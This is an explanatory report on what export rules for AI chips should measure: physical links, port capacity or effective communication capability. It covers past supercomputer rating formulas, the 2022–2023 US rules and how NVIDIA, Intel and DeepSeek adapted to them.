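# Physical Links or Communication Capability: What Should a Rule on AI Chips Measure?

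## What connects two AI chips, and what could a rule measure?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of those in data centers. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers train their largest models on thousands of these chips at once. The chips can share the work only if data moves between them quickly, so regulators and researchers have come to treat the connections between chips as a point of control. A rule about connections could keep an unlicensed company from assembling a supercomputer, or help one country check another's promise about the size of its training runs.

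A rule on AI chips could measure physical links, such as a cable that runs from one chip to another, or it could measure whether two chips can exchange data fast enough to train a model together. In many machines, the chips that are linked are also the ones that can exchange data that fast. But if an owner finds another route for the same data, whether they have broken the rule depends on its wording.

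### Why training needs many chips

A single chip is far too slow to train the largest AI models. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model once its training reached 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues cite this threshold in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). NVIDIA rates its current GPU, the Rubin, at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for training in 8-bit numbers. One Rubin running nonstop at that speed would need about 180 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand would need about a week if none ever had to wait for data.

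A single chip also has too little memory for a large model. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up P × s bytes, where P is the number of parameters and s is the number of bytes for each. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to work out what travels between chips. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes. A Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill seven of them. Training also needs memory for gradients, which give the direction and size of each parameter's next adjustment; for the running records of the optimizer, the procedure that makes the adjustments; and for activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the model to the next.

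Developers therefore divide the work, and how they divide it determines what the chips must send each other. If several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and read different text, the groups must combine their gradients to keep the copies in step. If one copy of the model is spread across several chips, those chips must pass activations to each other during the calculation. The communication speed that training requires varies widely by method. Communication can still take up a large part of the time in a modern data center, and Avesani and colleagues note that in some set-ups it is the main bottleneck. *FlexLink* (Shen, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) cites a measurement in which communication took as much as 43.6% of the forward pass, the part of a training step in which data runs from the model's input to its output. The measurement came from training mixture-of-experts models, which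 send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks.

### The connections and their speeds

Inside a server, NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data mainly over NVLink, a connection the company designed for this purpose. The number of NVLink links per GPU has grown from 6 on the V100 to 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes a server in which each of four GPUs has direct links to the other three. It also describes a newer server in which every link from a GPU goes to a switch, a chip that receives data at one port and sends it out at another, so no wire runs directly between GPUs. Switches have also let NVIDIA extend NVLink beyond a single server. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack, a cabinet of equipment, in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network. Ultra Accelerator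 Link and Unified Bus are newer protocols for similar work.

PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection between a server's central processor (CPU) and the devices around it, including GPUs. Two GPUs can also communicate over PCIe, through either a PCIe switch or the CPU's memory, but much more slowly than over NVLink. ServeTheHome reports that the Rubin, one of the newest chips, still has a PCIe port alongside its NVLink ports.

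Data travels between servers through network cards, over either InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, or Ethernet, the usual standard in data centers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of the machines behind one of its models, describes servers that each hold eight GPUs, with one InfiniBand card per GPU. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower NVLink to comply with export rules.

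Engineers describe any of these connections by its bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before data sent at one end arrives at the other. To a good approximation, a message of S bytes takes L + S/B seconds to arrive, where L is the latency in seconds and B is the bandwidth in bytes per second. The time depends mostly on bandwidth for large messages and mostly on latency for small ones.

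Two correct bandwidth figures for the same connection can differ by a factor of sixteen. Network makers count in bits and usually quote one direction, while NVIDIA counts NVLink bandwidth in bytes, which are eight times larger, and adds both directions together. An InfiniBand card rated at 400 gigabits per second therefore carries 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way. The H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth is the total of 18 links at 50 GB/s, counting both directions, so it is 450 GB/s each way.

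People who work with these machines do mix up the conventions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the H100's NVLink at 28 times the speed of PCIe, which is 900 divided by 32. But 900 counts both directions, while 32 appears to be a one-way figure for an older generation of PCIe, which Shen and colleagues list at 64 GB/s both ways. They give 128 GB/s for the PCIe port in an H100 server, which makes the like-for-like ratio about seven. Published figures for the Rubin's network cards also follow different conventions. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU, while NVIDIA now gives 0.45 terabytes per second. Converted to one direction, these are 200 and 225 GB/s, so the later figure is an eighth higher even though it is written as a smaller number.

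Speeds from here on are in gigabytes per second in one direction, with a label wherever a source or a law counts both.

| Connection | What it joins | Usual published figure | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H800 | GPUs in a server | 400 GB/s, both directions | 200 GB/s |
| NVLink, H100 | GPUs in a server | 900 GB/s, both directions | 450 GB/s |
| NVLink, Blackwell (the generation after the H100) | GPUs in a server or rack | 1,800 GB/s, both directions | 900 GB/s |
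| NVLink, Rubin | GPUs in a server or rack | 3 TB/s, both directions | 1,500 GB/s |
| PCIe, fifth generation, 16 lanes | GPU and CPU | 128 GB/s, both directions | 64 GB/s |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet card | Servers | 400 Gb/s, one direction | 50 GB/s |
| Network cards, per Rubin GPU | Racks | 0.45 TB/s, both directions | 225 GB/s |

(NVIDIA's general page on NVLink has a higher number for the Rubin, 3.6 TB/s in both directions, which NVIDIA marks as preliminary.)

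Within a single generation, NVLink is several times faster than the network. The ratio is nine for an H100 with a 400 Gb/s card, four for the H800, and between six and seven for the Rubin. But the type of a connection is a poor guide to its speed after a few years, because a newer chip's network connection can be faster than an older chip's NVLink. A Rubin can send data to another rack at 225 GB/s, which is more than an H800 can send over NVLink to another chip in the same server.

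These are all maximum rates. DeepSeek's engineers got about 160 of the H800's 200 GB/s over NVLink, and they assume they will get 40 of the 50 GB/s that a network card offers.

The connections differ much less in latency than one might expect. For a 64-byte message, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 3.33 microseconds over NVLink and 2.8 over InfiniBand when both machines connect to the same switch. Across several switches, InfiniBand takes 3.7 microseconds and the Ethernet variant used in AI clusters takes 5.6. These delays matter more as bandwidth increases. In one of the paper's examples, GPUs running a finished model exchange about 6 million bytes at a time. At 50 GB/s this takes 121 microseconds, so a delay of 3.33 microseconds adds under 3%. At 900 GB/s the transfer takes only 6.7 microseconds, and the same delay would add about 50%.

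### Link, port capacity, effective capability

A rule could use any of three quantities as its legal test.

A *link* is a physical connection, in copper or optical fiber, between two ports with no switch or processor in between. An inspector can in principle check whether a link is present. A wiring rule is one that depends on whether a link is present.

*Port capacity* is the maximum combined rate at which a chip can send and receive data through all its external ports, excluding the connections to its own memory. A port rule limits this rate. Port capacity is a property of a single chip and doesn't depend on what the owner plugs in, so a buyer or a customs officer could read it off a specification sheet.

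*Effective capability* is the highest combined rate, over all paths, at which two chips or two groups of chips can exchange data with a tolerable delay. A path is any route data can take from one chip to the other. It may be a single link or several links joined by relays, which are devices such as switches, servers or other chips that receive data and pass it on. A capability rule limits effective capability. The definition includes delay because a van full of hard drives can average many gigabytes per second, but its data would arrive too late to synchronize a training step.

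In a server where every NVLink connection ends at a switch, no link runs directly between two H800s, so an owner who had promised not to link them would have kept the promise. Each chip has a port capacity of 528 GB/s, counting both directions, with 400 from NVLink and 128 from PCIe. The network card adds nothing to that sum because, as Shen and colleagues point out, its traffic reaches the GPU through the same PCIe port. They expect NVIDIA's later GB300 to give network traffic its own route, which the sum for that chip would have to include. The effective capability between the two H800s is about 160 GB/s over NVLink alone, going by DeepSeek's experience, and somewhat higher with software that uses the slower routes at the same time. Standard software leaves PCIe and the network cards idle while NVLink is busy. When Shen and colleagues spread the traffic over all three on a server with eight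 H800s, they raised the bandwidth of operations in which all the GPUs exchange data by up to 27%.

Suppose the owner now moves one of the two chips to a different server. The chips still have no link between them, and each still has a port capacity of 528 GB/s, but they can now exchange data at only 40 or 50 GB/s over their own network cards. A capability rule with a limit of 100 GB/s would forbid the original arrangement and allow the new one. A wiring rule or a port rule would treat both arrangements the same.

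Even the lower figure can vary, because effective capability depends on the two chips and everything around them, including the software. For example, Shen and colleagues mention a system called FuseLink, which makes idle GPUs relay traffic to the other network cards in their server, so one GPU isn't necessarily limited to the speed of one card.

A wiring rule can also treat two pairs of chips differently when their bandwidth is the same. In the four-GPU server from *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, each GPU has six links of 25 GB/s, two to each neighbor. Any pair there is directly connected at 50 GB/s, the same bandwidth as two H800s in separate servers with a network card each. The rule would cover the pair in the old server but not the H800s.

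### What the rule is for

The facts a regulator needs depend on the purpose of the rule on connections. The rule may ban large clusters, at least for some owners. O'Gara and colleagues discuss such a ban for cases where the risk of harm is high enough to justify stopping unauthorized parties from combining advanced chips into a supercomputer. The regulator then needs to know that no fast route exists between chips that are supposed to be separate, because one overlooked route is enough to defeat the ban.

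A rule may also cap the size of a cluster without restricting owners who stay below the cap. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the manufacturer assembles a pod, a fixed group of chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. In the other, each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and connects to no more than a set number, which a regulator can raise or lower. Both designs require someone to count the chips in a group and establish that little data can cross its boundary.

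A rule could also restrict nothing and only require owners to declare which chips work together. The 2023 executive order, for example, required companies that rent out computing power to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 Gb/s (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A second order revoked it in January 2025. The computing threshold equals about 5,700 Rubin GPUs at 8-bit training speed, or some 80 racks, and the network threshold is 12.5 GB/s, a quarter of what one of DeepSeek's network cards carries. Such a rule allows fast connections, but owners may leave chips out of their declarations. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report some of the chips in a training run and conceal the rest.

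Under all of these rules, one party, the *prover*, must convince another, the *verifier*, that a claim about the prover's chips is true. The prover is usually the owner of the chips, and the verifier is a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government. The verifier may have good reason to distrust the prover, who may in turn have legitimate grounds for not letting the verifier inspect the data center and read its traffic.

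Much of the work on this problem relies on *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its own identity or configuration that an outsider can check. In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. The device then takes a measurement, such as which firmware (built-in software) it has loaded, and signs the result with its private key. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature. If the signature is genuine and the private key has stayed secret, the statement came from that device and nobody altered it on the way. Whether the statement is true, and whether it covers what the rule is about, depends on what the device can measure.

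The drafter of a rule has to decide whether two chips count as connected because of the wire between them, what their ports could carry, or how fast data can get from one to the other by any route. Each test corresponds to a different statement from the device. For the first, a device might attest to the identity of what is at the other end of its cable; for the second, to the speed of its own ports; and for the third, to the rate at which it has exchanged data with a distant chip.

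## How did supercomputer export rules decide which processors count as one machine?

Export regulators faced this choice decades before large language models. A government that limits the speed of exported computers has to decide which processors count as one computer. Otherwise a seller could get around the limit by shipping a few hundred small machines for the buyer to connect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the US rules. It largely follows the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The bureau rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) from 1991 to 2006 and has used Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) since then. Neither formula measures how fast two processors can exchange data, though CTP came closer.

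### Partial credit for a connection

A technical note in *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the US control list as it stood in 2001, contains the full CTP method. The exporter first worked out how many operations per second each processor could perform, and multiplied the result by 1/3 + W/96, where W is the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Operations on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full and operations on 32-bit numbers counted two-thirds. This gave each processor a theoretical performance, TP, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The exporter then listed the processors from fastest to slowest and combined them:

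CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is a coupling factor, which gives a processor partial credit according to its connection to the rest. If the processors shared memory, every C was 0.75. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, C was a base value multiplied by a bandwidth factor k. The base value was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256 and 0.30 for any beyond that, presumably because large machines waste more of their capacity on coordination. The bandwidth factor was

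k = S/20, or 1 if S was above 20,

where S is the sum of the maximum data rates, in megabytes per second (MB/s), of all the channels connected to that processor. This is close to a port capacity, since it adds up a processor's channels without regard to what is at the other end. There was one exception: k did not apply to processors 2 to 12 if their TP was above 50 Mtops.

An exporter using the formula did not add up processors joined by a local area network, by shared input/output devices, or by any "communication interconnection implemented by 'software'".

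Take 64 identical processors of 200 Mtops each. Suppose the channels at each one add up to 10 MB/s, so k is 0.5. Processors 2 to 12 get 0.75 under the exception, the next 20 get 0.375 and the last 32 get 0.30. The total is 200 × (1 + 8.25 + 7.5 + 9.6), or 5,270 Mtops. The limit in the 2001 list was 6,500, so this machine would have been below it. Doubling the bandwidth would have put it above:

| How the 64 processors are connected | CTP in Mtops |
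|---|---|
| Local area network | 200 |
| Channels of 10 MB/s per processor | 5,270 |
| Channels of 20 MB/s or more per processor | 8,690 |
| Shared memory | 9,650 |

Bandwidth above 20 MB/s made no difference to the score, and this ceiling became obsolete. By 2001 the same list had a separate limit of 1,250 MB/s on connecting equipment, more than 60 times as high. Even Gigabit Ethernet, an inexpensive office and cluster network, carries 125 MB/s. An Ethernet cluster scored low only because the rule excluded local area networks by type.

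It also became hard to tell shared memory from separate memory. In the early 1990s a machine with many processors clearly had one or the other. Then manufacturers began to sell computers with non-uniform memory access (NUMA), in which a processor can use the memory on every board but reaches the memory on its own board faster. In *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004), the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to treat these machines as if their memory were separate, as an advisory committee of industry and government experts had recommended. For 512 identical processors, each on its own board with fast channels, treating the memory as separate rather than shared lowers the CTP of the same hardware from about 384 times the performance of one processor to about 207 times.

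### What a regulator wanted from a number

By then the bureau wanted a different formula, because CTP had become difficult to calculate and ranked computers badly. CTP gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap mass-market processors could now do quickly for video and sound. This overstated those processors' usefulness for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Ordinary machines scored about the same as vector supercomputers, which have special hardware for performing one operation on a long row of numbers and mattered more to national security.

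People had been suggesting alternatives to CTP since 1999. Some wanted to simply count processors, and others wanted a more rigorous formula that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) rejected all of them for mainly practical reasons, because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

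*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), drafted by the same advisory committee, lists the bureau's requirements for a rating system. The system had to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it had to produce a single number for a given computer. Exporters could usually calculate a rating under the new formula from published sales literature, without running tests.

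Effective capability would meet these standards poorly because it varies with the software and with where the buyer installs the chips. Port capacity meets them much more easily. But the bureau was writing a rule for exports, where the seller knows the product and may know little about where it will be installed. A regulator who can inspect a working data center has less reason to insist on a published specification.

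### One machine or a thousand

To calculate Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), the exporter multiplies each processor's clock frequency by the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications it completes per cycle, then by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. The exporter adds the results to get the APP in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. The formula has no coupling factor, so each processor's weighted performance is either included in full or left out.

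Two notes to the formula set out which processors to include. Note 5 excluded combinations connected by local or wide area networks, shared input/output connections or software, much as CTP had. Note 6 required exporters to count processors together if they were specially designed to work together and shared memory. It required the same for groups with separate memories that worked together through "specially designed hardware".

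Most of the difficult cases fell between the two notes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security handled them by naming products. Exporters had to add up the scores of servers linked by a proprietary high-performance network, such as SGI's NUMAlink or IBM's High Performance Switch. If the servers were linked by a common industry-standard network, such as Ethernet, InfiniBand or Myrinet, the cluster had the score of its fastest single server.

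In the guide's examples, a 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processor completes two operations per cycle, giving it 0.0052 teraflops, or 0.00156 WT after weighting. A server with four of them scores 0.00624 WT, and so does a cluster of any number of such servers connected by Ethernet. The Cray XT3 used Opterons of the same speed on Cray's own network, and with 4,096 of them it scored 6.39 WT. The 2006 limit was 0.75 WT, so the Cray scored more than eight times the limit, while 1,024 Ethernet servers, also with 4,096 processors in total, scored less than a hundredth of it.

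| Machine | Network between servers or nodes | Processors | Processors counted | APP in WT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opteron servers | Ethernet | any number | 4 | 0.00624 |
| HP zx6000 | Myrinet | 128 | 2 | 0.0036 |
| Cray XT3 | Cray's own | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6.39 |
| IBM Cluster 1600 | IBM High Performance Switch | 672 | 672 | 1.57 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 10,240 | 512 | 0.98 |

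The IBM system is the clearest test of the rule because it consists of 48 ordinary IBM servers and a special switch. If the owner connected the same servers over InfiniBand instead, the score would fall from 1.57, about twice the limit, to the score of a single server, which is about 0.036, or about a twentieth of the limit. Calculating this change doesn't require the bandwidth of either network.

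The SGI machine has both kinds of connection. Up to 512 processors form a node on the company's NUMAlink network, and up to 20 nodes communicate over InfiniBand and Ethernet. Only one node counts toward the score, so the machine scores the same with 512 processors as with 10,240. One full node was over the limit of 0.75, but a node of 390 processors would have scored just under it. By the same arithmetic, a buyer could have had any number of these smaller nodes without exceeding the limit.

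The Bureau of Industry and Security had reasons for this that had little to do with network performance. In setting the limit, it considered what the government could control, which it took to be proprietary and vector systems. It also pointed to Chinese clusters, built from commodity parts, that were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. A license requirement for Ethernet clusters would have been very hard to enforce, since the servers and switches were for sale everywhere. The type of network indicated fairly well what a foreign buyer couldn't get elsewhere, but it was a much weaker measure of what the buyer could compute, and would become weaker still as standard networks got faster. Under the guide's reading, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight connected over InfiniBand, would have counted as a single server.

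The guide also covers computers that could run faster than they do on delivery. If only the manufacturer or its agent could unlock the extra speed, the exporter used the speed at shipment and recalculated the score if the manufacturer later raised that speed. If a processor had several modes, the exporter used the one with the highest score. So the score reflected what the buyer could make the machine do without the manufacturer's help. An AI chip whose maker has disabled some of its ports raises the same question of whether the buyer could turn them back on.

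### Limits on the connecting equipment

A limit on the finished computer's score doesn't stop a buyer from importing the parts separately, so the control list also covered parts. Entry 4A003.c covered circuit assemblies designed to combine processors into a machine above the limit, and 4A003.g covered the equipment that connects whole computers.

In 2001, entry 4A003.g covered equipment specially designed for the external interconnection of computers at more than 1.25 GB/s. It did not specify whether to count one direction or both, an ambiguity that still causes trouble with NVLink figures. The Wassenaar members revised the entry in 2009, and it now applies above 2.0 GB/s in one direction per link. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) that the higher threshold took account of connections that carry data both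 ways. The revised entry is also narrower, covering only equipment specially designed for "aggregating the performance" of computers.

The limit applies to each link, so it doesn't restrict the total. A device with ten links of 1.9 GB/s each would be below the threshold, although together they carry 19 GB/s. A device with one link of 2.1 GB/s would be above it if it met the other conditions. A port rule would rank the ten-link device higher.

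Although the rule was about links, the entry exempts internal connections such as the backplane of a cabinet, passive equipment, which presumably includes plain copper cables, and "network access controllers". Elsewhere in the 2001 list, *Category 4* counts local area network interfaces as network access controllers, so an ordinary network card was probably exempt at any speed. A modern 400 Gb/s card carries 25 times the threshold in each direction.

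The same list also contained an early port rule, entry 4A994.c, which set a lower tier of control for assemblies that combine processors. It applied if the maximum data rates on all channels "available for connection" to other processors added up to more than 40 MB/s, whether or not the owner used those channels. In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted a test for individual microprocessors from the list of electronic components. It covered a chip with more than one bus or serial port providing a "direct external interconnection" to parallel microprocessors at over 150 MB/s. Because the test required a direct connection as well as a minimum speed, two chips that communicated through some other device might have fallen outside it.

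### From special hardware to shared memory

The revised Note 6 no longer mentions specially designed hardware. Exporters now add up processors on the same piece of silicon, as well as processors that are specially designed for aggregation, operate simultaneously and share memory. Processors share memory under the note if any of them can reach any memory location in the system through hardware that moves the data directly, without software.

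This tests what the machine can do, so a manufacturer can't escape it by calling its network standard. The test depends on how processors reach data, not on bandwidth. Two processors that fetch each other's data directly at 1 GB/s share memory in this sense, but two that send each other messages through software at 50 GB/s do not. The Cray XT3 counted as one machine in 2006 because of its specially designed network. Under the revised note, it would count as one only if every processor could fetch data directly from all the others' memory.

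The limit has risen from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 70 WT. The latest increase, from 29 WT, took effect in March 2023. In *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the increase by saying that servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the old limit and that demand for database servers was growing in banking, health care and other industries. This fits a rule based on shared memory, since a large database server may well share memory across all its processors and a much more powerful cluster may not.

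American exporters still had to state a computer's APP on their license applications in August 2026. But APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI training relies on much shorter numbers, down to 8 bits, so a chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic could be excellent for training and have an APP of zero. In 2022, the United States wrote a separate threshold to control AI chips, with its own test of interconnect bandwidth.

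## Why did the United States drop interconnect bandwidth from its AI chip rule?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the new threshold in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), announced on October 7. Exporters needed a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and the bureau presumed that it would refuse most applications. A chip came under the new entry, 3A090, if it met two conditions. First, its processing performance, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches that score with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to have an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 GB/s, excluding transfers to and from volatile memory. The bureau deleted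 this bandwidth condition a year later.

### A limit on ports

The 600 GB/s limit applied to the total bandwidth of a chip's ports, whatever cable, protocol or partner chip was used, and it applied even before the chip was installed. NVLink, PCIe and Ethernet ports all counted toward the same total, whereas the 2006 supercomputer rule had treated standard and proprietary networks differently. Exporters used the highest rate they found in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

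The entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a manufacturer couldn't escape it by lowering the rate with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

The entry didn't restrict the devices that relay data between chips. A switch that only moves data does almost no arithmetic, so it could never reach the threshold of 4,800. When a commenter asked about parts for routers and switches, the bureau replied that it had not intended the new controls to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch as a computer.

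The same document created a second, much lighter port limit, entry 3A991.p, which required licenses for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. It covered chips that performed at least 8 trillion operations per second or had a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s, again counting both directions. The strict entry for China covered only chips that met both of its own thresholds for processing speed and transfer rate.

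### Chips made to fit

NVIDIA's A100, its leading data-center chip before the H100, was just above both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its 12 NVLink links carry 600 GB/s, counting both directions, and its PCIe port adds another 64 GB/s. The bureau presumably chose the thresholds with this chip in mind.

For China, NVIDIA made the A800, which had the same processing performance but only 400 GB/s of NVLink. With PCIe, its total was 464 GB/s, so it needed no license under the new entry. NVIDIA also slowed NVLink on the H800, which cut the total for all ports from the H100's 1,028 GB/s to 528 GB/s. The H800's AI performance stayed at about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. DeepSeek's engineers note that the H800 also has weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI training.

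Intel did much the same with ordinary Ethernet. Its Gaudi2 chip has 24 ports of 100 gigabits per second, or 600 GB/s counting both directions, and the version for China had 21. With another 64 GB/s for PCIe, the total fell from 664 GB/s to 589 GB/s. A wiring rule that named NVLink would not have covered this chip, whereas the port rule did at least force Intel to remove three ports.

All of this was legal, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out when the bureau revised the rule.

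### The 2023 revision

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry and dropped the bandwidth condition. A processing performance of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a data-center chip under the strictest controls. This made the rule stricter, because it still covered the chips that had met both conditions and now also covered the A800 and H800.

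The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned of other chips that could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those already restricted. It published no measurements to support this. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the new rule, adds only that the decision drew on public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. One passage in the rule contradicts the change. When a commenter asked how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, the bureau answered that it "retains this parameter". The revised entry contains no such parameter, and the press release says the bureau removed it, so the answer looks like a drafting error.

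*Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the change as replacing interconnect speed with performance density, and names the A800, the H800 and the Gaudi2 as the main targets. Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. After the change, chips with a processing performance of 1,600 or more came under the strictest controls if their performance density was at least 5.92.

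The bureau wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips that score 1,600 have the same combined performance as one that scores 4,800, yet the 2022 rule restricted none of them. Under the new rule, a data-center chip with a score of 1,600 avoids the top tier only if it has more than 270 square millimeters of advanced silicon, which makes it an inefficient way to buy computing power. The bureau no longer measured how fast chips could exchange data and assumed it was fast enough for a buyer to make many small chips work together.

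Exporters still have to determine when several chips count as one, and the revised rule bases this on physical attachment. According to CSET, exporters calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. The speed of the connection between chips therefore doesn't affect whether they are counted together. Two slowly connected chips on one board count as one, while two on separate boards don't, even if they share an NVLink network.

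A chip's connections can also still serve as evidence of what the chip is for. The rule is more lenient toward chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers, and CSET gives a socket for a high-bandwidth connection as an example of a feature that would indicate a data-center chip. Exporters of some less powerful chips must notify the government before shipping them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) requires these notifications to include the chip's processing performance, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed it.

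NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the earlier compromise by keeping the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and cutting processing performance to 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. Its silicon covers 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2.9. The H20 was just outside the notification tier, which covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more.

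| Chip | Processing performance | All ports, both directions | Under 3A090 in 2022 | Under 3A090 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1,028 GB/s | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 528 GB/s | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 GB/s | no | no |

### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the most detailed public account of training a large model on H800s. The clearest loss from the chip's reduced NVLink bandwidth was tensor parallelism, in which several chips split the computation within each layer and must exchange activations every time. DeepSeek avoided this method during training because it was inefficient at the lower bandwidth, but still used it in places when running the finished model.

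DeepSeek instead assigned different layers to different groups of chips and spread the model's many sub-networks, or experts, across servers. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips calculate on one batch of text while they exchanged data for another, which kept much of the communication from slowing the work. Each GPU also had its own InfiniBand card, which made up for some of the lost bandwidth.

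DeepSeek also changed the model. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. If the 8 experts were in 8 different servers, the sender would have to send 8 copies over the network. DeepSeek placed the experts in groups of 32, one group per server, and limited each token to experts in at most four servers. One copy crosses the network to each of those servers, and NVLink distributes it to the right GPUs inside. This at least halves the network traffic in the worst case, but the model can no longer choose freely among all 256 experts.

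The routing was restricted because the network between servers was the bottleneck, not because NVIDIA had reduced the H800's NVLink bandwidth. In practice the H800's NVLink is about four times as fast as a network card, so it can carry four copies of a token in the time the network takes to deliver one. With 8 experts spread over four servers, each server needs only two copies on average, so NVLink had capacity to spare even after NVIDIA's cut. An owner of H100s with the same network cards would have had the same reason to restrict the routing.

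Communication also used up computing power. DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores (15%) to handling network messages and forwarding data over NVLink. Some of this would have been necessary on an H100 too, because the cores were doing work that DeepSeek would like future chips to do in dedicated hardware.

The cluster of 2,048 chips still ran at 39% or 44% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations in the model's attention layers. DeepSeek didn't train the same model on H100s, so nobody can say how much the export rule slowed the cluster. Working within the rule required extra engineering effort, but it didn't prevent the company from training a model with 671 billion parameters.

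### The wrong quantity or the wrong number?

One explanation for the failure is that the bureau measured the wrong thing. The total bandwidth of a chip's ports includes its short, fast connections inside a server, which are a poor measure of how fast it can communicate with the other two thousand chips in a cluster. NVIDIA cut the total by almost half between the H100 and the H800, but the rate between servers did not change.

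But a capability rule with the same threshold would have done no better. A total limit of 600 GB/s across both directions is 300 GB/s each way. No chip can send data faster than its ports can carry it, so any chip below the port limit would also have been below the capability limit. The capability rule would even have allowed two H100s in different servers.

The threshold was perhaps too high, but a limit of 500 GB/s would have caught the H800 and not the A800, and NVIDIA could have brought the H800 under it by disabling another link or two. Stopping the traffic between DeepSeek's servers would have required a limit below 100 GB/s, which is what a network card carries counting both directions. An H100's PCIe port alone carries 128 GB/s, so a limit that low would have applied to practically every modern data-center GPU, including those with no NVLink. The bureau could have achieved much the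 same by controlling those GPUs by name. A limit in between would have ruled out some ways of dividing the work but not others, and how much that would have hurt depends on how much bandwidth each way needs.

Restricting only chips that met both the bandwidth and the arithmetic conditions weakened the rule more than the choice of threshold did. A manufacturer could avoid the restriction by failing either condition, and cutting bandwidth made a chip much less of a compromise for AI training than cutting arithmetic. The A800 lost a third of its NVLink bandwidth and the H800 lost more than half, but both kept all of the arithmetic performance that AI training uses. The H20 had its arithmetic performance cut instead, and buyers need between six and seven of them to match the arithmetic of one H100.

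If the bureau had replaced "and" with "or" in 2023 and kept the bandwidth limit, the rule would have covered the A800 and H800 for their performance and the H20 for its ports. But many chips with fast ports aren't AI chips, and a limit of 600 GB/s with no other condition would have restricted some of them too. AMD's EPYC server processors of that period, which are ordinary CPUs for web servers and databases, have 128 lanes of fifth-generation PCIe. These add up to 1,024 GB/s counting both directions, about the same as an H100. The risk of restricting such chips may be why the bureau used "or" only in the lighter entry.

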